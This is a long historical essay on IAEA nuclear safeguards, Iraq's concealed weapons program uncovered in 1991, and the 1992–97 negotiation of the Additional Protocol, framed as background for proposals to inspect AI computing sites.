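# The IAEA Additional Protocol: how it was negotiated after Iraq, which states refuse it, and what that suggests for access to AI computing sites

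## How nuclear inspections worked before 1991

The Additional Protocol is a voluntary agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. A state that accepts it gives inspectors more information and access to more places than under the older inspection agreements. The IAEA's member states negotiated the model text in 1996 and 1997, after inspectors in Iraq found a secret weapons program that had run for years alongside regular inspections. About 140 states without nuclear weapons now have a Protocol in force, but Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia do not.

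People who propose inspecting the data centers that train and run AI models study this history because the IAEA has spent decades persuading states to admit foreign inspectors to an industry with commercial and military secrets. The history is also a warning, because the original system was good at checking what states reported but poor at finding what they left out.

### The treaty and the agency

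The inspections rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in March 1970. The treaty counts the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), China, France and the United Kingdom as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and agrees to let the IAEA verify this by checking all the nuclear material in its civilian program. In return, the treaty recognises each member's right to civilian nuclear energy, and all members agree to share civilian equipment and knowledge and to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

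The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspections, but all have volunteered some civilian sites. They did so partly to answer the worry that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), but the argument continued. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich 2018) traces how smaller states came to see the system as supporting superpower dominance, and how governments feared that inspectors would spy for foreign industry or infringe national sovereignty.

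President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 as the keeper of an international pool of nuclear material for civilian use, and it opened in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. Its staff, the Secretariat, including the inspectors, work under a Director General and pledge to take no instructions from any government. The Board of Governors, made up of diplomats from 35 member states, oversees the Secretariat and approves agreements. Inspectors can find that a state's figures do not add up, but only the Board can decide that the state has broken its agreement. If it finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

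The IAEA has no general right to enter a country. It must first negotiate and sign an agreement with the state that sets out its safeguards there, which are the reports, measurements and inspections that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Before the NPT, these agreements mostly covered particular items, such as one reactor or one consignment of fuel. The American physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the US side in talks with Soviet scientists in 1955, compared the arrangement to a contract, saying that a country that asked for a kilogram of enriched uranium was not agreeing to thorough supervision of everything else it did. The NPT replaced this arrangement with an obligation covering a whole country.

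### Checking the books

A committee open to all IAEA members met from June 1970 to March 1971 to work out what the obligation meant in practice, and the Board approved its text by consensus that April. The IAEA published the text as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. An agreement on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), and every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must conclude one.

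*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest account of what the pre-1991 text covered and left out. Staff of two US national laboratories and a consultant wrote it with US government money. According to this history, the drafters of that text regarded obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium as the main obstacle to building a bomb, so they built the inspection system around tracking nuclear material.

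It works much like an audit. The state sets up a national accounting system and sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material. It also describes the design of each plant. The IAEA uses the design to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones small enough for someone to measure whatever goes in and out. From then on the state reports changes in each zone within 30 days of the end of the month, and from time to time the plant's operator stops to measure everything actually there. The arithmetic is simple:

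material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

If a plutonium plant starts the year with 500 kg, takes in 200 kg and ships 180 kg, its books show 520 kg. If the operator then measures 518 kg, two kilograms are unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to judge whether the cause is measurement error or theft. The IAEA's formal finding is the amount unaccounted for, with its margin of error.

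Inspectors judge missing material against the amount needed for a bomb. The IAEA's glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a weapon can't be ruled out, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The glossary also estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in about 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. Inspectors therefore need to check plutonium metal far more often.

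The rules limited inspectors quite tightly on routine visits. Inspectors could examine records and visit "strategic points", locations that the IAEA and the state had agreed in advance were enough for tracking the flow and stock of material. There they could take measurements and samples, and apply seals and surveillance equipment. They normally gave 24 hours' notice for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they could make some visits unannounced. A reactor could receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. The state could reject an individual inspector and have its own officials accompany the rest. The IAEA could request only the minimum information it needed, and a state with sensitive plant designs could keep the documents on its own premises for inspectors to read there.

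These terms were needed to get the text adopted by consensus, because governments disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be. The system seems to have worked for the material it covered. Rosenthal and colleagues, writing four decades after the treaty came into force, report no significant diversion of declared material under an NPT agreement. Their count could include only diversions that someone had detected, but the accounting was designed to detect them.

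### Correct and complete declarations

A state's declaration is *correct* if everything on it is where the state reports it to be, and *complete* if the state has left nothing off. An auditor who checks a tax return against the bank statements attached to it tests whether the return is correct, but will learn nothing about a second account at another bank.

On paper, a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) covered both declared and undeclared material. Its opening paragraphs give the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state, which means uranium, thorium and plutonium. But nearly all the practical procedures, set out in the second part of the agreement, start from the state's own reports, so inspectors went to places the state had named and measured material it had listed.

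Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the safeguards text and the people applying it, and they give good examples of poor application. The IAEA had a continuing right to go back and check that a plant still matched its declared design, but it rarely did so. It was also free to search scientific journals and the press for signs of hidden work, but it did not do that systematically. They suspect this reflected a tacit assumption that if a state cheated, another government's intelligence service would find out and tell the IAEA where to look. No government did so about Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

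This weakness was not a surprise. In 1947 the Soviet Union had proposed that nuclear plants stay in national hands, with periodic visits by international inspectors and special inspections where they suspected a violation. Roehrlich recounts that Western governments called this inadequate because it would not detect a clandestine weapons program. The French physicist Bertrand Goldschmidt later described the Soviet plan as a forerunner of the NPT. The main change by 1970 was that governments had become willing to accept this more limited form of inspection.

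### What states did not have to report

Some of the blind spots came from the text itself, and a careful government could exploit them without breaking its agreement.

Inspections before 1991 largely left out uranium in the early stages of processing. The full procedures began only when material was pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235, so they did not cover mines and ore-processing plants. A state had to report imports and exports of early-stage material, but not what it dug up and processed at home. It could also ask the IAEA to exempt limited stocks from safeguards, including up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, the amount that the IAEA's glossary now lists as one significant quantity. Natural uranium is a long way from a weapon, and a state would still need to enrich it or irradiate it in a reactor. Rosenthal and colleagues accept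 that the drafters in 1970 had to start somewhere if the system was to be affordable, but argue that the technical case for the cut-off weakened as enrichment and plutonium processing became cheaper and more widely available.

Safeguards did not cover work that involved no nuclear material. For example, engineers building gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, must make rotors, spin them and test them, usually over a long period, before any uranium goes in. Later the plant needs workshops for its piping and electrical gear. Such workshops are among the best early signs that a state means to enrich uranium, but under a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) the state could run them for years without telling the IAEA.

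Exporters saw no need to tell the IAEA about sales of nuclear equipment to NPT members. The treaty forbids its members to export specially designed nuclear equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material it handles will be under safeguards. If the buyer belonged to the treaty, the exporter presumed that this condition was met, since the buyer had already promised to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Export reports would have been useful because they came from a government other than the one under inspection, and they might have shown that a buyer was breaking its promise.

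The model agreement required states to hand over the design of a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material entered it, and left the deadline to a technical annex, the Subsidiary Arrangements. The standard wording there set the deadline at 180 days before the material arrived. That gave the IAEA enough time to plan inspections of a plant the state meant to declare, although by then concrete and walls might already hide the details inspectors most wanted to see. The rule also allowed a government to finish building a secret plant without breaking its agreement, because the deadline depended on when the government chose to bring in nuclear material. In 1991 the Secretariat told the Board that the notice was too short, and in 1992 the Board approved new wording that required a state to report a plant as soon as it decided to build it or authorised construction. The change took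 effect state by state, through exchanges of letters.

### Special inspections

If the IAEA judged that the information it had was "not adequate" for its task, the agreement allowed it to ask for a special inspection, which could go beyond the strategic points and the declared plants. The state and the IAEA had to consult at once, and any extra access needed the state's agreement. If they disagreed, the question could go to the Board or to arbitration. The Board could also decide that access was "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the state still refused, the Board could report it to the Security Council.

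In practice, officials came to regard special inspections as hostile acts that a Director General should attempt only with a compelling case. This made them hard to use where they were most needed, because the IAEA needed strong evidence to get into a hidden site and had few ways of collecting any without getting in. Up to 1993 it had carried out only one special inspection, in Romania, where a new government had invited it to clear up what the previous government had done.

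North Korea was the real test of the IAEA's power to demand special inspections. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single run. The IAEA's samples indicated several runs. The United States then supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant, where plutonium is extracted from spent reactor fuel. They looked like disguised waste stores, and the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea called them military sites and refused entry. Hans Blix, the Director General, formally requested a special inspection, and after another refusal the Board demanded one within three months, the first time it had used its power to do so. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach and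 went to the Security Council, which could not make it comply either. North Korea then negotiated a deal with the United States that froze the plants.

The old agreement had exposed North Korea's false declaration, but it had failed to get inspectors in because the government was willing to take the consequences of refusing them. Rosenthal and colleagues add that the false declaration was probably easier to expose than usual, because the suspect activities had all taken place at or next to plants that North Korea had declared. Iraq had put its largest secret plants at sites its inspectors had never had reason to visit.

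## Iraq's hidden program and what inspectors missed

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) was in force throughout the 1980s. The nuclear facilities it had declared were two research reactors and a laboratory for making fuel, all at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. The most sensitive material there was French and Soviet reactor fuel containing nearly 50 kg of highly enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors checked that fuel on 19 and 20 November 1990, two months before the Gulf War began, and later counts confirmed that Iraq had diverted none of it. These figures come from the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), which summarizes for the Security Council what the agency had learned about Iraq.

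IAEA inspectors checked whether Iraq's declared nuclear material was still where it should be. Iraq passed these checks while building a large nuclear weapons program. NTI, a US research organisation, counts ten major nuclear installations and more than 20 factories that supplied them. The IAEA did not learn until after the war that Saddam Hussein chaired the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission.

### The inspections of 1991

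The Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, and Iraq accepted them three days later. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of everything it held that could contribute to nuclear weapons. The IAEA would then immediately inspect the sites Iraq named and any others chosen by the UN Special Commission, which the Council created to disarm Iraq. The IAEA had 45 days to plan how to destroy or remove what it found, and 45 more to carry out the plan.

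Iraq accepted these powers without negotiation because it had lost a war, and the IAEA's Board deliberately kept them separate from ordinary inspections. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from a US national laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls the Board insisting that the work in Iraq was disarmament and not safeguards.

On 18 April Iraq denied having any material usable in weapons, although inspectors had checked its highly enriched uranium five months earlier. On 27 April it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim, in western Iraq. It left out its enrichment plants and bomb-making sites, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, an online digest of inspection reports from the Federation of American Scientists.

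The first inspectors arrived in mid-May. By the IAEA's account, every important building at Tuwaitha had taken a direct hit, so the team had to search the rubble for traces of a secret program. One group measured the reactor fuel while another inspected the rest of the site. The team also visited Tarmiya, a plant that at least one government had suspected before the war. Officials had told the inspectors to look there for gas centrifuges, which was the wrong enrichment method.

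Iraq had built Tarmiya for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). EMIS machines charge uranium atoms and send them through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly than uranium-238 and lands in a separate collector. The United States had used the method in the Second World War. Iraq chose it as its main enrichment method in late 1981, partly because centrifuges and lasers were harder to master and depended on export-controlled equipment.

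Before the inspectors came, Iraqi crews stripped the EMIS equipment out of Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, buried it, dug it up again and moved it between sites in convoys. Governments passed on intelligence about where it was, and the second IAEA team went looking for it in late June. Soldiers refused the team entry to the military camps that held the equipment. At Falluja on 28 June, guards stopped inspectors at the front gate. The inspectors photographed a convoy leaving by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

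The photographs made denial difficult, and on 7 July 1991 Iraq sent the Security Council a new declaration. It admitted to work on three ways of enriching uranium (centrifuge, chemical exchange and EMIS) but still claimed to have complied with the NPT. On 18 July the Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported this to the Security Council, the first time it had done so. The Council responded on 15 August with Resolution 707, which ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in fields such as medicine and farming.

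### What Iraq had built

Iraq planned two full-size EMIS plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, each to produce 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium (93 percent uranium-235) a year. But when the war began, Tarmiya had eight separators running intermittently, which had produced 685 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 3 percent. Smaller machines at Tuwaitha had produced 640 grams at 7.2 percent. The IAEA judged in 1997 that Iraq would have needed extraordinary luck to get 15 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Tarmiya before 1994.

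The centrifuge work started later and moved faster. In August 1987 Iraq gave up on gaseous diffusion, an enrichment method that needed more industrial capacity than the country had, and moved the team to a site at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad. Former employees of the German company MAN, which had helped to develop centrifuges for the European enrichment company Urenco, supplied drawings and about 170 technical reports. By mid-1990 Iraq had a working prototype with a carbon-fibre rotor, which ran on uranium gas for about 100 hours. A thousand such machines could have made 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a year.

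Inspectors saw the centrifuge factory at Al Furat on their fourth visit, in late July and August. Iraq said it had planned to make 200 centrifuges a year there, but the IAEA thought from the start that the real figure could have been as high as 5,000. Until 1993, Iraq denied that Rashdiya had anything to do with the program, and it played down the site's role for two more years.

Iraq also admitted that it had secretly put uranium into one of its safeguarded reactors and separated plutonium from it. Technicians carried out the separation three times in a laboratory at Tuwaitha and recovered about five grams, roughly 1/1,600 of a significant quantity.

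All of this was evidence of enrichment and separation, and Iraq continued to deny any work on a weapon. The sixth team arrived on 22 September and found the program's archive in Baghdad through a tip from a government. The next day Iraqi officials took back most of the papers for about six hours and, by their own later account, removed all the papers that came from the weapon design group. From 24 to 28 September they held the inspectors in the parking lot of the program's headquarters, in a dispute over the material the team had collected.

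The team still left with documents showing that Iraq had built a complex at Al Atheer to develop and produce nuclear weapons. On 14 October Iraq acknowledged that it had done weapons research, and on 21 October it admitted what Al Atheer was for.

### The crash program

One part of the program stayed hidden for another four years. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who had supervised Iraq's weapons programs, left the country, and Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents. Inspectors learned of a "crash program" that began after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq had planned to take the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb.

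Under the plan, chemists would dissolve the fuel and recover the uranium, a cascade of 50 centrifuges at Rashdiya would enrich it further, and another team would turn it into metal. The amount was probably enough for a weapon by the IAEA's standard of 25 kg of uranium-235. Engineers would adapt an existing missile to carry a one-tonne warhead up to 650 km. The IAEA later called the centrifuge schedule unrealistic and found that work on the centrifuges had barely begun when the war started.

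In *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), the IAEA concluded that Iraq's crash program to make a bomb from diverted fuel was separate from its long-term program. This matters because if Iraq had always intended to divert the fuel, its clean record in the 1980s would have been part of the plan. Iraq's main design for a nuclear missile would not have been ready until 1993, and work on a stopgap missile started only in August or September 1990. If Iraq had always meant to have a bomb from diverted fuel by 1991, it should have started on the stopgap much earlier. The argument is suggestive at best, because it depends on Iraqi statements about dates.

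The inspectors who counted the fuel in November 1990 correctly found that it was all there. They could not have learned from the count that Iraq was planning to take it, and if Iraq had done so between visits, they could only have raised the alarm afterwards. Wider access to hidden sites might have revealed the preparations at Rashdiya, but it would not have stopped a government that was ready to break its agreement openly.

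### How the old rules let it happen

Rosenthal and colleagues match each gap in the basic agreement to what Iraq concealed. Some of Iraq's actions breached the rules, while others were activities it was not yet required to report. The table lists the main sites outside Tuwaitha, using the findings of the IAEA and of Rosenthal and colleagues.

| Site | Purpose | Position in January 1991 | Did Iraq have to report it? |
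|---|---|---|---|
| Al Qaim | Extracting uranium from phosphate | 109 tonnes of uranium produced | No, the material was at too early a stage |
| Al Jesira | Purifying uranium for enrichment | 99 tonnes of uranium dioxide produced | Yes |
| Tarmiya | EMIS enrichment | Eight separators running intermittently | Yes |
| Ash Sharqat | EMIS enrichment | About 80 percent built, no separators | Not yet |
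| Rashdiya | Centrifuge development | Prototype working, about 4 kg of uranium gas made | Yes |
| Al Furat | Centrifuge manufacture | Under construction, some machine tools delivered | Not yet |

Routine inspections were limited to agreed points, and Iraq took full advantage of this at Tuwaitha. In buildings there that no inspector had ever entered, some of them next to inspected ones, it ran EMIS separators, converted uranium into the compounds needed for enrichment, separated plutonium and worked on the neutron source that sets off a bomb.

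Some of the secret work took place at declared facilities. Inspectors checked the Italian uranium at the fuel laboratory, but the IAEA later found that technicians there had also processed undeclared uranium from Brazil and from Iraq's own plants. Iraq irradiated uranium to make plutonium in a reactor that was under safeguards. Restricted access explains less in these two cases, because inspectors were already visiting both facilities.

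**Early-stage material.** Uranium from Al Qaim went to Al Jesira, which turned it into feed for the enrichment program. Iraq did not have to report Al Qaim, so the IAEA had no starting figure for this uranium and could not notice that Iraq had left it out of its accounts. Iraq also supported secret research at Tuwaitha with small amounts of material that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards.

According to the IAEA's accounting, Iraq reported both consignments of ore concentrate from Portugal and the first from Niger, but not the second from Niger, which weighed 139 tonnes, or 24 tonnes of uranium dioxide from Brazil. Rosenthal and colleagues, by contrast, credit Iraq with properly declaring the ore concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal. Neither Niger nor Brazil was then a member of the NPT, so neither had to report the sales, and the IAEA did not hear about the Brazilian material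 until July 1991.

Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) needed workshops to make magnet poles, ion sources and power supplies. Like the centrifuge workshops, these handled no nuclear material, so Iraq did not have to report them, and exporters did not have to report what they sold.

The eighth inspection team traced some of the purchases. Its findings, which the IAEA (1991) reported to the Security Council that December, show how hard it was for any one factory to see the pattern. A large foundry in western Europe took an order for six big iron pieces from Iraq's State Electric Establishment. At about the same time, a European company ordered 28 pieces, six of them identical to the Iraqi order. The foundry sent those to a German port, where someone redirected them. Inspectors concluded that many of the pieces were cores for Tarmiya's magnets, but accepted that the foundry could not have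 told their purpose from the rough iron. They thought that companies selling purpose-built centrifuge machinery must have known what it was for, or could have worked it out.

An export register would have shown the two iron orders together only if it had covered large iron castings. It would have worked better for centrifuge parts. German customs officers seized a shipment of these at Frankfurt airport, and in the year before the war several governments were tracking and blocking Iraq's purchases. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that these governments may have kept the information from the IAEA because it did not point to a particular site in Iraq.

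Under the 180-day rule for reporting new plants, Iraq could legally have completed Ash Sharqat and Al Furat in secret. Rosenthal and colleagues say the same of Al Atheer, but the IAEA reported that Iraqi technicians had used uranium metal in casting experiments there, which would have required Iraq to report the plant earlier. Iraq broke the rule at Al Jesira and Tarmiya, which were already handling uranium.

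The IAEA first took swipe samples in Iraq, wiping surfaces with cloth and analysing single particles for traces of nuclear work. Until then, only national intelligence services had used the technique. It let inspectors link equipment that the Iraqi army had blown up and buried in the desert to buildings where Iraq had denied any nuclear work. Samples from around Tuwaitha also kept showing uranium enriched to 93 percent. Iraqi officials suggested that a disgruntled citizen had planted it, which the inspectors thought highly unlikely. But in 1997 the IAEA still saw no sign that Iraq had made or bought more than a few grams of weapon-grade material.

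Iraq was also the first case in which the IAEA relied heavily on intelligence from governments. The basic agreement did not rule out either method.

### Weak rules or unused powers?

If the IAEA missed Iraq's program because its rules were too weak, it needed new legal authority, but if it had failed to use the powers it had, firmer management and a Board willing to back it might have been enough.

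Tuwaitha is the best evidence that inspectors had powers they did not use. Inspectors could have rechecked the design of declared buildings, sampled surfaces in them and asked for a special inspection of the buildings nearby. After 1991 some governments told Hans Blix that he already had the authority he needed and should simply use special inspections.

The former official in the PNNL interviews, who helped run the reform that followed, thought this missed the point because "the issue is never physical access, the issue is always information". A right to inspect any site does little for an agency that does not know which site to ask for. He had a stake in the reform, but Tarmiya supports his view. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have acted on the suspicions about Tarmiya even if a government had shared them a year earlier, because the bar for a special inspection was so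 high.

The IAEA's unused powers could plausibly have exposed some of the work at Tuwaitha, which was mostly on a laboratory scale. They would have done little to reveal the production plants, which were in places the IAEA had no reason to visit and used uranium and equipment that nobody had to report to it. To find those plants, the IAEA needed new kinds of information that states would have to agree to provide. Weak rules therefore seem to be the better explanation for why inspectors missed the most important part of the program, though they do not excuse what inspectors missed at Tuwaitha.

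### North Korea and South Africa

North Korea also tested the IAEA's old powers in the same years, and it refused a special inspection in 1993. Its officials had promised Blix access to any place he wanted, and they let inspectors take swipe samples before the Board had approved the method for ordinary safeguards. The plutonium in the samples did not match anything North Korea had declared. IAEA staff then showed the Board American satellite pictures, and the governors were "stunned to silence", according to one account quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues. Until then, the IAEA had been reluctant to accept outside intelligence.

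South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after years of running enrichment plants that no inspector had seen. That September, the IAEA's members asked the Director General to check that its declaration was complete. South Africa cooperated more than Iraq had, letting a team of senior inspectors go wherever they thought necessary and take samples.

South Africa had not mentioned any weapons program, and arguably did not have to if it no longer held weapons or undeclared material. But the inspectors found a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, under a concrete pad that workers were using for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned nuclear test laboratory just outside the fence of the Pelindaba research site. They asked about both, and about discrepancies in the uranium accounts. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It then let the IAEA interview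 former managers and workers, and the agency concluded that there was no sign of missing material.

Iraq was also legally obliged to produce its scientists, and did so slowly and reluctantly. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687 (1991)* (1997), counted 34 inspection teams, 573 site inspections and 5,057 person-days of work between May 1991 and July 1997, excluding routine monitoring. Even then, the IAEA told the Security Council that it could not guarantee that Iraq's account was complete. It wrote that any attempt to prove that a whole country was hiding nothing would inevitably leave some uncertainty, and that how much to accept was a political judgement.

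## Programme 93+2 and the negotiation of 1996–97

After Iraq, Hans Blix had to ask for wider access from governments that had not been defeated in a war and could refuse. Most of them had nothing to hide. The IAEA and its members took nearly six years to agree on a text.

### The quick steps of 1992 and 1993

The Secretariat started with powers it already had on paper, asking the Board in November 1991 to confirm that the IAEA could make special inspections at places a state had not declared. The Board agreed in February 1992 but said it expected them to "only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues find it unclear whether the governors expected cheating to be rare or expected the IAEA to hold back even when it suspected cheating. Blix also planned a small unit to assess information about undeclared work, including intelligence from governments. Germany and Belgium complained that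 the Board's decision did not mention intelligence.

The Board met some resistance when it replaced the 180-day rule with a requirement that states report new plants much earlier. India thought such early information was trivial and expensive to collect. Brazil and Argentina, which later stayed out of the Protocol, suggested as a compromise that states hand over a design in stages.

Blix's January 1992 plan for tracking trade was much more ambitious. States with a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) would report their exports, imports, production and stocks of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and inspectors would check that imported equipment was where it should be. Canada and the United States opposed reporting on the production of equipment. Japan opposed the whole equipment plan because it would have required large changes to national law. Blix asked the Board to put off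 deciding on the checks, and Canada welcomed this as a decision to abandon them. He asked the governors what they would give in return for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small.

In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors settled on a modest voluntary scheme. States would report exports and imports of nuclear material and exports of listed equipment, with no routine checks. The list came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting countries that coordinate their controls. Mexico had objected to endorsing the guidelines of a small group of countries, so the Board recorded that it was using the list "for reasons of convenience only".

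### Programme 93+2

In September 1992 Blix asked an advisory group of experts how the IAEA could meet its new tasks while cutting costs. In April 1993 the group recommended that inspectors take environmental samples, search public sources and get more information from governments. It also recommended access rules like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments had just finished negotiating.

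To help pay for this, the experts suggested that the IAEA could drop some of its frequent visits to stores of spent reactor fuel if it became better at finding hidden reprocessing plants. A state could not get plutonium out of the fuel without such a plant.

Governors liked the direction of the reforms but worried about the consequences. Spain rejected any reform that would raise the budget substantially, and Germany feared that the IAEA would look like an "international police force". Most governors wanted to see the legal, financial and political implications before deciding. In December 1993 the Secretariat presented a program to work these out. It began that year and had two years to produce proposals, hence the name Programme 93+2.

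A manager and six task officers ran Programme 93+2, with help from the IAEA's legal and external relations staff. Governments volunteered sites for trials, and twelve countries hosted tests of environmental sampling. By February 1995 the team had concluded that samples taken at or near a nuclear site were a powerful way to check for undeclared work there, but it had not decided whether the method was practical at longer distances. Canada took part in the trials but told the Board in December 1994 that it was still unsure of the legal basis for the extra access.

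The team also charted all the known routes to weapons-usable material and then to a weapon, so that analysts could look for signs of each. These signs included purchases of dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. France was sceptical and warned that feeding data to computers could become an end in itself.

Cost came up at almost every meeting. Developing countries feared that stricter inspection would reduce the technical assistance they received from the IAEA, and governments of all kinds complained that the Secretariat could give them little more than estimates. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996), Blix told the Board in December 1995 that costs would rise briefly, after which the new measures would be cost-neutral.

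### The dispute over legal authority

In February 1995 the Secretariat asked whether the IAEA already had the right to do what Programme 93+2 proposed, and set out two readings of the existing agreements. On the first, a CSA obliges the IAEA to verify that a state has no undeclared material, so it must also give the IAEA the powers needed for that verification. On the second, the duty to verify does not imply those powers, and the agreement must state each one explicitly.

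The Board debated this in March 1995:

- **Egypt** preferred the restrictive reading, for legal reasons.
- **Spain** wanted to read the agreements by their purpose. It cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty's words take their meaning partly from its object and purpose. The purpose of safeguards was to prevent diversion to weapons, and none of Blix's proposals openly contradicted the agreements. The Board or the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members, could therefore settle the matter by declaring how it interpreted them.
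- **The European Union**, represented by France, wanted an "additional, explicit and voluntary commitment" from each state for anything that went beyond the existing agreements.
- **The Group of 77**, which represents developing countries, agreed that several measures needed new authority and asked for more discussion of the legal form.

The Secretariat replied that the Board could interpret its own documents generously, but that the IAEA could not decide alone what a safeguards agreement meant, because the agreement has two parties. States could also voluntarily let inspectors do more, but they could withdraw that permission at any time. For a more stable arrangement, the IAEA needed a further legal instrument with each state.

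The Board left the legal question open but stated that safeguards should verify that declarations were both correct and complete. In May 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures it thought it could take under existing authority, such as sampling in places inspectors could already enter, remote monitoring and the use of public information. Part 2 contained measures that needed new authority, such as access to places beyond declared facilities. In June the Board let the Secretariat go ahead with Part 1, and the Secretariat used these powers widely. By mid-1997 inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states, according to the IAEA's follow-up report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards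 System* (1997).

Spain's reading had a basis in the text, because the old agreement obliges the IAEA to see that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use. Germany argued along similar lines in December 1995 that special inspections already dealt with the hard cases and that the IAEA needed a new "safeguards culture". But many Part 2 measures concerned workshops and research that involved no nuclear material, so they were difficult to fit under an agreement about nuclear material. North Korea had also just shown that a right is of little use to inspectors when the state disputes it.

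The United States wanted to avoid settling the exact limits of the IAEA's old powers, so it suggested that states could grant the new powers in any binding form, provided the content was the same. The European Union wanted identical terms for everyone, and governments eventually agreed on a single instrument. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the fundamental question of how far the old powers extended received relatively little debate, and that avoiding it had a drawback. Once governments had written the new powers into a separate agreement, it became politically hard, and perhaps legally impossible, to claim that the IAEA had them in states that did not sign.

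The NPT obliges a state to conclude a safeguards agreement, but the IAEA cannot add to that agreement without the state's consent. This is the main reason the Protocol is optional. During the negotiation, Algeria got the foreword changed so that it no longer described states as "willing to" strengthen safeguards, and the final version refers to protocols "that are to be concluded". Nobody proposed or debated a duty to sign, although these words could suggest one. The foreword is strict only about content, requiring any state with a CSA that accepts the Protocol to accept all of it.

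### Committee 24

By June 1996 the Secretariat had written three drafts, and the United States wanted the Board to approve the third, arguing that five years of study was enough. Most other governments wanted to go through the text themselves. After twelve hours of debate, the Board set up a committee open to all IAEA member states. It became known as Committee 24 because it was the twenty-fourth the Board had created.

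Delegates from 61 states attended, with observers from two intergovernmental organisations. They met in Vienna four times:

- **2–4 July 1996:** a first reading of the Secretariat's third draft, after which governments sent in written amendments.
- **1–11 October 1996:** a second reading. The chairman then wrote a fourth draft, with rival wordings side by side in square brackets.
- **20–31 January 1997:** a reading of that draft. The chairman wrote a fifth draft during the session and a sixth a few days after it.
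- **2–4 April 1997:** agreement on the final text.

The Board approved the text unchanged on 15 May 1997. The committee could work this quickly because the Board had already settled or dropped many questions since 1991. The official records summarise the formal debates but leave out the private bargaining, where delegates probably resolved many of the hardest points.

### What the nuclear-weapon states would accept

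Governments without nuclear weapons objected to carrying the whole burden. In the Board's June 1996 debate, 28 of the 32 governments that spoke raised this point. Algeria complained that developing countries would again carry most of the burden.

The technical case for including the five nuclear-weapon states was weak, since there is little point in searching for a secret weapons program in a state that openly has one. Spain conceded this in July 1996, but argued that finding hidden programs elsewhere would take the cooperation of every country. Russia warned that inspecting the vast number of facilities in the nuclear-weapon states would be very expensive.

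In October 1996 the five nuclear-weapon states joined India, which was outside the NPT, in asking for a title that limited the Protocol to states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. By January most of the five had decided to accept some of the measures. The chairman announced an understanding that they would tell the Board what they would accept before it voted, so that both groups of states could move with "a certain degree of parallelism". Britain then tabled a text on behalf of all five, under which each would choose for itself the measures that could help non-proliferation and were consistent with its NPT duty not to help others get the bomb. Australia wanted them to choose in consultation with the IAEA, but China and Russia objected, and the chairman removed that wording.

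The offers on 15 May varied widely. President Clinton wrote that the United States would accept the entire Protocol except where it involved information or places of direct national security significance. Britain and France offered measures covering activities that involved non-nuclear-weapon states, and agreed to admit inspectors. Russia and China also limited their offers to activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states, but would not admit inspectors under the Protocol.

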